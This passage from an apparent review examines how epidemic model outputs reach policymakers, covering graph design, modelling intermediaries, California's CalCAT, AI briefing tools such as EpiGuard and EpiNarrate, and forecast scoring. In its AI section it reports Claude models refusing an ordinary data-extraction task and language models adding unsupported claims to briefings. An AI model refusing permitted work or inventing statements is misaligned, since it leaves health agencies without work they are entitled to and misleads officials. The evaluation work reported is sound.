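These findings describe what people remember liking, and 15 of the 27 interviewees were modellers, who make the graphs. Hadley, Holliman and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy*, list four ways a graph can fail: it is cluttered, misrepresents the idea, shows a measure the policymaker can't use, or conflicts with what the reader already believes. Asking people which graph they prefer would catch clutter but could easily miss misrepresentation, since a misleading graph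 can seem clear. Hadley and colleagues suggest an experiment in which policymakers look at pairs of graphs and write a short brief about each one for a colleague. Researchers could then check whether the briefs convey the graphs' intended messages.

### Experiments with other readers

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from people who aren't policymakers. In October 2020, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues showed each of 1,200 Californians one of 16 charts of the same data on COVID-19 deaths (*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, 2022). Participants rated the risk to themselves and others on seven-point scales before and after seeing the chart.

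Charts of cumulative deaths raised the ratings by about a third of a point. Charts of weekly deaths left them roughly unchanged overall, though a weekly chart with a 50% interval lowered them by about a fifth of a point. People may simply have reacted to the direction of the line, since a cumulative line can never fall and weekly deaths in California were falling at the time. In December, a second experiment added New York, where deaths were flatter than in California. Cumulative charts consistently raised the ratings across both experiments, while the effect of weekly charts varied.

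The changes are small, and a higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. But a health department that switches from weekly to cumulative figures could change how worried people are without any change in the epidemic.

Readers can also misread graphs of rapid growth. *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review, describes a study in which 1,980 people in 43 countries tended to read exponential growth as a straight line. If weekly admissions go from 50 to 100 to 200, such a reader might expect 300 next, although 400 would continue the pattern. Showing people the raw numbers before the graph reduced the error, so the last few weeks' figures are worth printing above the curve.

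A "low confidence" label may make managers more cautious about a risk rather than lead them to discount it. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which participants used forecasts to decide whether to issue blankets. The forecasts were drawn as quantile dotplots, in which each dot is an equally likely outcome, so a reader can judge a risk by counting dots. (For the surge ward, about seven dots out of 20 would lie above 500 beds.) Participants made more cautious choices when the forecasters were less sure of their prediction. With no information about the forecasters' confidence, they took more risk than was optimal.

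This is encouraging for the label in the specimen briefing, though managers with real budgets may not behave like volunteers in a hypothetical exercise. Some participants also always issued blankets or never did, regardless of the forecasters' confidence.

Healthcare workers have trouble with intervals too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that forecasts care demand and staff absences on a ward over the next 30 days. The nurses and shift planners who tried it often misread its 95% prediction intervals, and the uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. The loss of confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is vague, but the misreading is a problem. A briefing can avoid much of it by giving the chance of a named event, such as running out of beds, and leaving the interval to the longer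 document.

### The people in between

Better graphs and software remove only some of the obstacles. In a review for *BMC Digital Health*, Johncox, Zai and Hobson (2026) collected 118 barriers from 26 studies of computer systems that support decisions about infectious diseases. They sorted the barriers into 51 kinds, of which 22 were technological, 16 organisational and 13 human. More than half the kinds concerned people and organisations. These counts don't show which barriers did the most damage, and most of the systems dealt with a single disease.

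One job for people is what Hadley and colleagues call "re-translation". The official who hears the modeller's explanation has to repeat it to someone more senior, who may repeat it again, and each of them can lose a condition or a range. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the same 27 interviews, describes how the UK handled this. SPI-M had one academic co-chair and one from government, supported by civil servants with modelling experience. Those civil servants agreed the heading of each slide with Cabinet Office officials. They judged the headings by whether a policymaker who read nothing else would understand the implications.

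That is a good test for any briefing, but it covers only the advice going to ministers. For most of 2020, the same committee didn't know what ministers wanted to achieve, even though it had a clear route for advising them. An intermediary should return from each meeting with the objections, the options that ministers have ruled out and the next decision date.

Hadley and colleagues sort countries into five groups by the size and structure of their modelling capacity and its closeness to government.

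| Arrangement | Example | Who turned results into advice |
|---|---|---|
| Small modelling capacity, usually with close government links | Hong Kong | An epidemiologist |
| Large modelling capacity with close government links | Kenya | The most senior modellers |
| Separate teams, with results combined by non-modellers | South Korea | An infectious disease specialist |
| Large capacity led by a government team | Canada | The Chief Public Health Officer |
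| One government team | Peru | A department director at Peru's CDC |

People in countries with similar arrangements described more similar problems than people in countries in the same region or income group. Hadley and colleagues found no best arrangement, but they warn that separate teams may be ineffective. Isolated modellers in Uganda, for example, struggled to find support. The researchers interviewed only two people in most countries, so the grouping could change with more interviews.

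The table also helps explain why researchers and policymakers in poorer countries told Owek and colleagues that they liked intermediaries least. In three of the five low- and middle-income countries that Hadley and colleagues studied, the most senior modeller explained the results. Having someone do this job matters more than whether that person is a separate intermediary. Where modellers work outside government, though, Hadley and colleagues think it is critical to have someone inside government who can interpret the work and argue for it.

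Another solution is to move modellers into the organisations responding to the epidemic. Japan brought some into its health ministry during the first wave, and the UK seconded some to the Cabinet Office. Christen and colleagues recommend placing modellers in surveillance units or emergency response centres. Modellers who sit beside the people collecting the data learn its faults sooner and can ask for different data before the next report.

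### What officials can tell the modellers

Officials also know things that aren't in a model. Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, tested this at a workshop on 20 November 2024. They asked 114 public health officials, epidemiologists and modellers two questions about the coming flu season in Pennsylvania, and allowed five minutes for each. The first was what share of flu cases would be H3, a type that often causes more severe symptoms, and the second was how high hospital admissions would peak. The H3 share turned out to be 40%, and admissions peaked at 4,318.

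| Outcome | Probability from the group | Probability from a simple model |
|---|---|---|
| The true H3 share | 25% | 6% |
| An H3 share below 20% | 1% | 38% |
| The true peak | 5% | 7% |
| A peak below 200 admissions | 3% | 21% |

The group did better than the model at forecasting the type of flu and about as well at forecasting the peak. Neither predicted how high the peak would be, because it was more than three times as high as in any of the previous three seasons. One participant had reasoned that "Prior flu seasons have peaks around 1K in January". The group's forecasts of the H3 share were also much less spread out than the model's, a sign of overconfidence. The comparison covered only one season in one state, and a more sophisticated model might have beaten the group.

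The participants' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. They cited a poor match between the vaccine and the virus, falling vaccine uptake, and the disruption of recent flu seasons by COVID-19. A model fitted only to past admissions cannot account for any of these. The 2021–22 season peaked at just 200, which helps explain the model's low peaks, but several participants recognized that the COVID-19 years were not normal.

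An intermediary could collect such knowledge every week by asking two or three officials for a numerical estimate and a reason for it. The best time to ask is before they see the model's forecast, because they may otherwise repeat it. If the model gives a 33% chance of running out of beds and the ward sister says 60%, she may know that a nearby care home is about to close. The modellers can then add the patients expected from the home, or at least mention them under data confidence.

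### California's CalCAT

California has maintained both a tool and the staff who support it since June 2020. CalCAT, the California Communicable diseases Assessment Tool, is a public website run by the state's health department. Thakur, White and colleagues describe how their team runs it in *Keeping a modeling-driven public health dashboard relevant* (2025). The site collects every publicly available model of California's epidemics and shows nowcasts of Rt, forecasts of hospital admissions and occupied beds, and scenario projections for the state, its regions and its counties. Some of the models may not be public anywhere else, according to *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*.

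The team combines the models by taking the median of their results. It tried machine learning and weighting, but the median did better in most cases and is easier to explain. Health department leaders consistently preferred the combined result to separate results from several models.

Each day an automated process looks for new results and loads them into a private version of the site, which staff review before they update the public one. The review is necessary because outside models sometimes stop without warning, and others keep updating automatically after their results have become plainly wrong. Someone has to notice these problems and contact the model's owner. This work and the team's own modelling have occupied four to ten people.

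The team also runs "Open House" meetings with local health departments, which were weekly at the height of the pandemic and are now monthly (Linton and León, 2026, *CalCAT*). Staff present the latest results, including some that aren't public, and local officials describe what they are seeing. More than a third of California's 61 local departments attended regularly even after the federal emergency ended, and more than half came occasionally.

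The team has changed the tool in response to what local officials say at these meetings and in regular surveys. It shifted its focus from intensive care beds to ordinary hospital beds when better treatment kept more patients out of intensive care, and it gave less priority to case forecasts as testing changed. It added influenza in 2022, and a combined measure of respiratory illness now includes RSV.

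CalCAT's projections of intensive care capacity supported California's regional stay-at-home order in the winter of 2020–21, and its results went into weekly updates for state leaders. Both claims come from the state health department's own staff, who don't explain what officials would have done without the projections. The evidence that a health department can keep such a service running for years is therefore stronger than the evidence that the service improves decisions. CalCAT also might not have lasted, because it started with emergency money, borrowed staff and volunteers.

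### How close should modellers be to government?

Modellers who work inside a ministry can learn what it is trying to achieve, get data sooner and hear about a decision in time to inform it. But they may start to produce what the ministry wants to hear, or the ministry may use their work as cover for its decisions. When Hadley and colleagues asked interviewees about their biggest mistakes, one regretted letting policymakers express more certainty than the models supported. Another regretted the use of worst-case scenarios to justify actions, especially in public.

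Formal independence does not always stop scientists from fitting their modelling to what they expect politicians to accept. Many of the scientists on the UK's SAGE committee worked at universities, yet they left an early lockdown out of their modelling because they thought ministers would reject it. Better contact might have helped, because someone could have asked ministers whether they would consider one.

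A modelling group that is independent of government can still depend on another funder. Oliwa, Guleid and colleagues (2025), in *Framework to guide the use of mathematical modelling in evidence-based policy decision-making*, note that foreign governments' agencies and international organisations mainly fund modelling in most countries. The work may follow the funder's priorities rather than local ones. Some researchers in poorer countries worked through the pandemic without a salary. Hadley and colleagues report that New Zealand and South Africa have since discontinued their formal modelling committees for lack of long-term funding.

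New Zealand's modellers were close to decision makers but independent of them. They dealt directly with senior officials, and the chief science adviser did most of the initial explaining. This arrangement may be hard to copy in a larger country, where a modeller is less likely to know the minister's adviser personally.

A more practical approach is to have the people who help define the question and explain the answer work close to the decision maker, and to open the code, assumptions and past forecasts to outsiders for checking. CalCAT provides much of this openness by publishing technical notes, an archive of results and the source code for a basic version of the site. Universities also regularly contributed models to Canada's government team. Governments may reasonably want some advice in private before a decision, but they can agree in advance how soon afterwards the modellers may publish.

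Hadley and colleagues recommend making formal agreements before an emergency, with government departments rather than individuals, because individuals may leave. Such an agreement should also specify who decides the final wording of a heading. An official who helps to word a slide can make it clearer, but can also make it more comfortable for the minister. If a manager at the hospital group wants to change "a one in three chance that we will run out of beds" to "some pressure on beds", the modeller should have the right to refuse.

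## Using AI systems to translate model outputs

It takes a skilled analyst to correct the data, run the forecast and write the briefing every week, and many health departments don't have one. Developers are now building AI systems to do parts of this job. Most use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many are agents, in which the language model plans the steps and runs other software to carry them out.

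### What AI systems do now

Health agencies' use of AI is furthest along in gathering reports. WHO (2026) announced in October that it wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours by 2030. Using AI to identify possible threats is one of the five main initiatives in its plan, according to allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026). In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), a WHO official in Africa said that epidemic intelligence had already cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence covers much more than AI, so not all of that reduction is due to AI.

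Other systems are still at the research stage. *ARIES* (2026) describes a set of agents that answer questions using WHO and CDC outbreak reports. An exploratory European study found that AI could gather scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026).

Extracting numbers from research papers is harder. Modellers need these numbers when a disease is new to a place, for example to estimate what share of patients will die. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five language models' answers with experts' records on dangerous diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. It used F1 scores, which combine how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the right answer it found, and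 have a maximum of 1.

The best model scored 0.87 at deciding from the full text whether a paper was relevant. No model averaged above 0.67 at filling in details, such as a value and the group of people it described. As with the early COVID-19 admission rates, a figure applied to the wrong group can make a whole forecast wrong. Anthropic's Claude models refused the task altogether, so an agency that depends on one company's model should check for refusals before an outbreak.

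AI has done best at building forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, scores them on past data and keeps improving the promising ones. The finished program then produces the forecast. Google reported that the program's error for COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25 was 11% lower than that of CDC's ensemble.

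Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of Google's gain in accuracy over CDC's forecasters to revised data. Google's programs had used the corrected figures available after the season, while CDC's forecasters had only the preliminary ones. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure was later revised by 1% or less, but Google's error was 31% lower where the revision exceeded a quarter. However, an updated version of Google's system competed in real time in 2025–26, without this advantage, and topped the leaderboard for all three diseases it covered.

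The case for having a language model predict the numbers itself is weaker. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds no established evidence that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised models. It cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

*EpiWorld* (2026) goes beyond forecasting to policy advice. A language model proposes policies, a simulation estimates what each would do, and experts decide whether to approve them. As with any causal scenario, the advice depends on the assumed effect of each policy.

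### How EpiGuard works

EpiGuard combines most of these tasks in one system. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (*EpiGuard*, 2026), of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describe it as an early-warning platform for more than 50 infectious diseases. They presented it in October 2026.

1. A user asks about a disease in a particular place. The agent looks for a saved procedure for that combination and plans the work.
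2. It retrieves the data. EpiGuard monitors eight official sources on their own release schedules, so it often has the latest figures before anyone asks.
3. It sorts the evidence into one of three regimes. Evidence is "absent" if there are no past counts, "sparse" if there are a few, and "abundant" if there are enough to test a forecasting model.
4. With abundant evidence, it runs more than 30 forecasting models, from repeating the last value to large neural networks. It hides the most recent weeks, checks which model predicts them best and uses that one. With absent or sparse evidence, a language model reads official reports and makes no numerical forecast.
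5. It assigns one of four risk levels: OK, WATCH, WARNING or CRITICAL.
6. It writes a report with a summary, risk factors and recommended actions. Software checks that the required parts are present and that a report without past data contains no numerical forecast.
7. If the report passes, EpiGuard saves the procedure for next time.

Wei and colleagues call the last step self-improvement. However, a report can pass every check and still give the wrong warning, and EpiGuard will then save the procedure that produced the report.

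### Where the forecasting gains come from

Wei and colleagues tested EpiGuard's four-week-ahead forecasts on 15 weekly series, which covered the share of tests positive for five respiratory infections in China and case counts for ten diseases in the United States. EpiGuard beat the next best system by 9.68% on the Chinese data and 14.04% on the American data, averaged over two measures of error. The table gives both measures: MASE, which compares the error with that of a simple forecast, and RMSE, which gives extra weight to large misses. Lower is better for both.

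| System | China, MASE | China, RMSE | US, MASE | US, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard | 1.38 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 30.45 |
| Best rival system | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.09 | 34.08 |
| Toto 2.0 alone | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 30.51 |
| Moirai 2.0 alone | 1.62 | 1.80 | 0.92 | 29.72 |

Toto 2.0 and Moirai 2.0 are two of the models in EpiGuard's pool, both trained in advance on many kinds of data. Using Toto for everything would have beaten the same rivals by about 13% in China and 12% in the United States. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having recent forecasting models available, and little from the agent's choice among them. That choice is hard to make well because, with more than 30 candidates and only four weeks of results to compare, a model can easily come first by luck.

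Pooling the models was still reasonable, because nobody could have known beforehand that Toto would do so well, and the best single model differed between the two countries. A pool also protects against relying on a model that performs poorly, as Moirai did on the Chinese data. But these tests used past data, so EpiGuard may be less accurate in real time if it has to work from figures that later change.

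### What the risk levels mean

When evidence is abundant, EpiGuard compares the latest figure and the forecast with the disease's history. It starts at the top of this table and stops at the first level where either condition is true.

| Level | Latest figure | Or the forecast | Share of weeks on a stable series |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL | At or above the 90th percentile | Its highest value is above the past maximum | 10% |
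| WARNING | At or above the 75th percentile | Its highest value is at or above the 90th percentile | 15% |
| WATCH | At or above the median | It trends upward | 25% |
| OK | None of the above | None of the above | 50% |

The last column follows from the definition of a percentile. If a disease has no long-term trend, its weekly figure is at or above the median in half of all weeks and at or above the 90th percentile in a tenth of them. These shares are based only on the latest figure. The forecast can raise an alert level but never lower it, so at least half of weeks will reach WATCH or higher. A health department following 50 stable diseases should expect about five CRITICAL alerts in an ordinary week.

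Each label covers the same share of weeks for a cold virus as for a disease that kills half its patients. Flu will be labelled CRITICAL for about five weeks in an average year. Because flu is seasonal, most of those weeks will fall around the winter peak, which hospital managers already expect.

EpiGuard's published rule can also give odd results for rare diseases. If a state has had no measles in more than nine weeks out of ten, the 90th percentile is zero. A week with no cases is "at or above" zero, so the rule labels it CRITICAL. The published rule makes no exception for this case, though EpiGuard's software may handle it separately.

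EpiGuard's rule also leaves out uncertainty and treatment capacity. For example, the hospital group with 360 occupied beds and 500 staffed beds has a median forecast of 450 occupied beds in two weeks. If its past occupancy had a median of 370, a 90th percentile of 460 and a maximum of 520, the rule would give WATCH, because the forecast is rising but stays below the 90th percentile.

| Situation | Chance of running out of beds | EpiGuard's level |
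|---|---|---|
| A very precise forecast, with a 90% interval of 420 to 482 | Under 1% | WATCH |
| The original forecast, with a 90% interval of 300 to 675 | 33% | WATCH |
| The original forecast, with a tenth of staff off sick | 50% | WATCH |

The group agreed to open its surge ward above 20%, so it should open the ward in the second and third situations but not the first. EpiGuard's reports can include charts with prediction intervals, but the level does not reflect them.

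### Were the levels ever tested?

Wei and colleagues measured the accuracy of EpiGuard's forecasts and the cost of running the system. They didn't check how often a week rated CRITICAL came before a serious outbreak, or how often a serious outbreak began in a week rated OK. They describe an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, in which EpiGuard's forecast rose before the official notice while rival forecasts stayed mostly flat. That is encouraging, but one outbreak isn't enough to tell how many false alarms the system gives.

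The levels that a language model assigns have even less support. All 15 series in the main test had enough history for numerical forecasting, so the test didn't measure how the system performs when evidence is absent or sparse. Because the language model uses the same four labels as the numerical forecasts, an official who hears "CRITICAL" in a meeting won't know whether it came from ten years of counts or from a language model's reading of two news releases.

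Human experts also judge the risk of a new outbreak from a few reports, but people can question them and often know how good their earlier judgements were. The developers could start to build a track record for the language model by hiding the history of well-documented diseases from it and comparing its risk levels with what happened next.

Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models with multiple-choice questions about epidemiological research papers. The best scores were 93.5% on recalling facts from a paper and 86.8% on combining several findings. It didn't test any of today's strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

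Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can forecast. The team sorted two sets of questions by topic, one with 475 questions and the other with 478, and fewer than ten in each (about 2% at most) are about forecasting or outbreak response. The questions also come with the paper that contains the evidence, while an analyst in an outbreak has to work out which reports to trust. The team warns against treating a good score as evidence that a model can guide real public health work.

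### Errors in AI-written briefings

A language model can make a wrong number sound as convincing as a right one. To reduce this risk, *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) separates the calculations from the writing. The system works out how the scenarios differ, calculates the comparisons and picks the most informative ones before a language model writes the summary. It compares two scenarios only if they match in everything except the feature of interest. For example, it compares boosters for everyone with no boosters only if the assumption about the virus is the same in both scenarios.

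To test an AI system that translates epidemic model outputs, researchers used it on three rounds of projections from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub and compared it with language models that received the data directly. A second language model checked the figures.

| System | Round | Figures judged correct | Experts' main findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNarrate | 17 | 100% | 62% |
| EpiNarrate | 18 | 89% | 44% |
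| EpiNarrate | 19 | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 100% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 60% | 38% |

EpiNarrate was no more accurate than GPT-5.5, but it covered more of the findings and used a much smaller language model. Its coverage was higher partly because, in the test, the models that received the data directly saw only a sample of it. The checker made mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

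Some errors would have been serious in a real briefing. In round 19, Claude described the COVID-19 projections as a study of influenza and got their start date wrong by a month. Another system left out the scenario names and wrote that "the model projects 1,707 deaths". A reader would take this for a prediction, although the figure applied only under one set of assumptions.

Outright invention may be less common. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured how often language models added information that the data they were analysing couldn't support. The rate was zero for most models, but it averaged 4.1% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and reached 6.2% on hospital records. Some of the added information may have been true, since the models could have remembered it from training. But if an agency publishes 50 briefings a week with 20 statements in each, a 4% rate would mean 40 unsupported statements a week,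 and readers wouldn't know which ones they were.

A summary can also mislead even if all its numbers are correct, for example by giving the surge ward's median of 450 beds but omitting the chance that the ward runs out.

Officials may then accept the wording or the risk level without checking it, especially if they are busy and the tool has usually been right. Officials made no decisions in the tests of EpiGuard or EpiNarrate, so those tests can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

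### Safeguards

Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues, in *The Digital Health Perspectives*, conclude that people must keep ultimate responsibility when public health agencies use generative AI. This is reasonable, but a tired analyst who approves 50 reports in one afternoon is formally responsible for them and may still miss errors, so the tool has to make errors easy to find.

The most important safeguard is to have ordinary code calculate every number and use the language model only to describe the results. For the surge ward, the code would give the language model a record of the probability, the date, the number of staffed beds and the option the probability applies to. Code should also write the sentence that states the risk, from a fixed template, and leave the surrounding explanation to the language model. If the language model wrote that sentence, checking that each number appears in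 the record would not catch every error. "Opening the ward leaves a 33% chance of running out" would pass, even though 33% is the risk without the ward.

Every other claim should link to the report or calculation behind it, and the tool should delete any claim that has no source. EpiGuard already records where its data came from, when it retrieved them and which period they cover, and EpiNarrate keeps all its prompts and responses. If the hospital manager asks why the briefing mentions an outbreak in a care home, the duty analyst should be able to open the original notice within seconds. A link doesn't prove that the tool read the source correctly, so someone still has to check the claims that could change the decision.

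The people accountable for the decision should set the thresholds, and the language model should have no way to change them. EpiGuard's percentiles are at least fixed and published, so anyone can work out what they imply, as shown above. But the developers who chose them don't know what a surge ward costs or how many false alarms a particular hospital can tolerate.

The tool also needs a way to give no assessment. EpiGuard gives no numerical forecast when it has too little data, but it still has to choose one of its four levels. A fifth option, "not assessed", would be more accurate. It could leave people without a warning when they most need one, because a new disease starts with almost no data. In that case, the tool can immediately send the reports it has found to a named expert, who can set the level and sign it.

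Finally, staff should be able to overrule the tool, and the tool should log who did so, when and why. After the winter, the hospital group can use the log to check whether its analysts' changes made the warnings better or worse. If nobody has changed a level all season, the tool may have been excellent, or analysts may have deferred to it without checking. Asking analysts, perhaps once a month, to write down their own estimate before they see the tool's would help to show which.

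### Where there is no intermediary

These safeguards depend on someone being available to check. In many places nobody is, and the realistic alternative to an AI briefing is often a table of raw counts or nothing. AI systems also take little time and computing to run. EpiNarrate processes a round of projections in three to five minutes, and EpiGuard uses about 15,000 language-model tokens (pieces of text) per task.

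AI can also help a country's few specialists do more. In November 2026, a network of malaria modellers ran a training session in which participants used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to forecast a real measles outbreak. AMMnet's *Working with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how they gave Codex the first eight fortnightly observations and asked it to predict the next eight. The agent sped up the exploratory work, but participants still had to judge which model to use and how far to trust the result.

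The places with the fewest intermediaries also tend to have the least data. Seven of EpiGuard's eight sources cover China, the United States, England, the EU and its neighbours, Canada, Singapore or Japan. The eighth is WHO's global flu database. For a disease such as cholera in Malawi, EpiGuard would probably have to rely on the language model's judgement, the part of the system that nobody has tested. A ministry could act on a bad answer if it has no experienced epidemiologist who might notice the problem.

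AI is easier to justify there for tasks whose results a non-specialist can check. It could collect official reports in one place, remind districts that haven't sent their counts, and ask a hospital manager how many beds are staffed and how long it takes to add more. Code could then calculate the chance of running out of beds and put it in a standard briefing. For risk levels based on little data, several countries could share an epidemiologist at a regional centre, who would review the AI's drafts and take calls from the ministries that receive them.

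## Testing whether the tool improves decisions

The hospital group will want to know if a briefing led to better decisions, whether an epidemiologist or an AI system wrote it. Forecasters measure their accuracy every week, but Rao and colleagues found no objective assessment of whether outbreak modelling was useful. An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision, so the group has to test forecast accuracy and decision quality separately.

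### How forecasters measure accuracy

Most epidemic forecasters use the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the field's de facto standard. It gives the error in the units of the forecast, such as beds, and lower is better. It adds up how far the median was from the outcome, how wide the prediction intervals were, and how far outside them the outcome fell:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{|y-m|}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k-l_k) + d_k\right]\right)$$

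Here y is the outcome, m is the forecast's median and K is the number of intervals. Each interval runs from l to u, and α is the intended chance that the outcome falls outside it, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. d is the distance from the interval to the outcome, which is zero if the outcome is inside. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams for 11 intervals.

Forecasters can't expect to improve this score by submitting a forecast that differs from what they believe. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) reports that they could in CDC's flu challenge until the 2018–19 season, because its score gave credit for near misses.

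Suppose two teams forecast the hospital group's bed demand two weeks ahead, and 520 patients then need a bed.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 450 | 480 |
| 90% interval | 300 to 675 | 462 to 499 |
| Half the median's error | 35 | 20 |
| Interval width × 0.05 | 18.75 | 1.85 |
| Distance outside the interval | 0 | 21 |
| Weighted interval score (sum ÷ 1.5) | 35.8 | 28.6 |
| Chance of needing more than 500 beds | 33% | 4% |

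Team B's forecast is more accurate, but a manager who used it would leave the surge ward closed, and 20 patients would have no bed. With Team A's forecast, the manager would open the 54-bed ward, and every patient would have a bed.

One outcome can't show which team is better. If Team B's 4% is reliable, keeping the ward closed will turn out to be right 24 times in 25. The weighted interval score covers every part of a forecast, but the ward decision depends only on whether the chance of exceeding 500 beds is above 20%. Gerding and colleagues point out that forecasters adopted the standard weights because the resulting score approximates another established score, not because the weights suit any public health decision.

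Different accuracy scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a day when 190 people turn out to need a bed. A planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. The second has the better weighted interval score because its numbers are closer to 190, but the first has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues suggest choosing the score according to the consequences of each kind of error.

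### Scoring the decision instead

Gerding and colleagues score a forecast by what would happen if officials followed it. Their allocation score is for officials who must divide a fixed supply, such as ventilators, among several places. The calculation has four steps.

1. Fix the total supply, and count each person who goes without as an equal loss.
2. Divide the supply as the forecast implies, so that every place has the same predicted chance of running short.
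3. Wait for the outcome and count the people who would have gone without.
4. Subtract the number who would have gone without even under a perfect division, because there wasn't enough for everyone.

In symbols, with y for the need in each place, x for the amount sent there and T for the total supply:

$$\text{Allocation score} = \sum_i \max(0,\ y_i - x_i) - \max\left(0,\ \sum_i y_i - T\right)$$

Suppose two regions will need 70 and 50 beds, and officials have 100 to share. They divide the beds in proportion to the forecasts, which is the best division if both regions' forecasts have the same shape.

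| Forecast | Total error | Beds sent | Patients without a bed | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 100 | 120 | 58 and 42 | 20 | 0 |
| 95 and 25 | 50 | 79 and 21 | 29 | 9 |

Suppose two regions have 70 and 50 patients and share 100 beds, so at least 20 people must go without. A forecast of 140 and 100 patients is double the true number in each region, but dividing the beds in proportion to it leaves none empty because the ratio is right. A forecast of 95 and 25 is much closer to the true numbers, but dividing the beds the same way gives the first region nine more than it needs.

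The same forecast of 140 and 100 can be bad for other purposes. If officials could buy beds, it would lead them to buy 140 more when 20 would be enough. The choice of forecast matters less when supply is far above or below need. With 300 beds, both regions get enough under either forecast, and with 20 beds, no beds go unused under either.

Gerding and colleagues tried the score on two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states during the first Omicron wave. They assumed a supply of 15,000 units of a medical resource, with each new patient needing one. The table shows the six best methods, with scores averaged over 13 weeks.

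| Method | Avoidable shortage | Accuracy rank among nine models | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 389 | 2nd | 70 |
| Share by population, with no forecast | 464 | – | – |
| Forecast Hub trained ensemble | 483 | 4th | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 3rd | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 1st | 67 |
| Forecast Hub baseline, which repeats the latest figure | 594 | 5th | 93 |

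The most accurate model was the fourth best for dividing the supply. Only the hub's ensemble did better than sharing by population, and its advantage was 75 units, or half a percent of the supply.

The forecasts for 3 January 2022 show that an accurate model can still be a poor guide to dividing a supply. The JHUAPL-Bucky model was the second most accurate of ten but the third worst for allocation. Its forecasts were close in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select predicted too few admissions overall but had the best allocation score because its proportions between states were better.

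The reordering was fairly modest, since the same four models ranked highest on both measures. The test covers only one wave and an imaginary resource, and it ignores fairness between states. The forecasters didn't know their forecasts would be scored this way, and might have worked harder on the differences between states if they had. The score doesn't work for vaccines or anything else that changes how many people fall ill. A rule based only on population beat eight of the nine models, which is the most important finding for someone building a tool.

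### Users want the peak

In the survey by Christen and colleagues, 81% of respondents in high-income countries, 92% in upper-middle-income countries and 61% in lower-middle-income countries named the epidemic peak as a measure they valued. But the peak is one of the hardest things to forecast.

In the winter of 2024–25, Schienle and colleagues ran eight models in real time to predict doctors' consultations for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones in Germany. The nowcasts were good, apart from a bias after Christmas. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that outcomes fell inside the intervals about as often as they should, and most models beat simple benchmarks. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they predicted that admissions would start falling in late January, but admissions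 kept rising until mid-February. A hospital that relied on these forecasts and restarted planned operations in early February would have done so while admissions were still rising.

The ensemble, which combined the models, was among the best performers, but unlike ensembles in earlier projects, it didn't consistently beat the individual models.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still miss the peak because calibration is averaged over the whole season. If a model's 90% intervals miss the observed value in two weeks out of 20, they contain it in exactly 90% of weeks, as they should, even if both misses come at the peak.

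Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, conclude that no one can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while it is still spreading. They find that predictions are reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast. Suppose a county has 100 flu admissions this week and the number doubles every week. Weekly admissions will peak at about 400 if the wave turns in two weeks and about 1,600 if it turns in four, but this week's data could look the same in both cases.

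In August 2024, experts consulted by CDC expected the winter's flu peak to be similar to or lower than the previous one. Flu hospitalisations instead reached 13.5 per 100,000 people in a week, the highest weekly rate since the 2010–11 season, according to *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*. But the outcome the experts considered most likely for the combined peak of flu, COVID-19 and RSV was correct, because lower peaks for the other two diseases offset the flu. Their combined forecast would therefore still have been useful to a manager who only needed to know the total number of beds.

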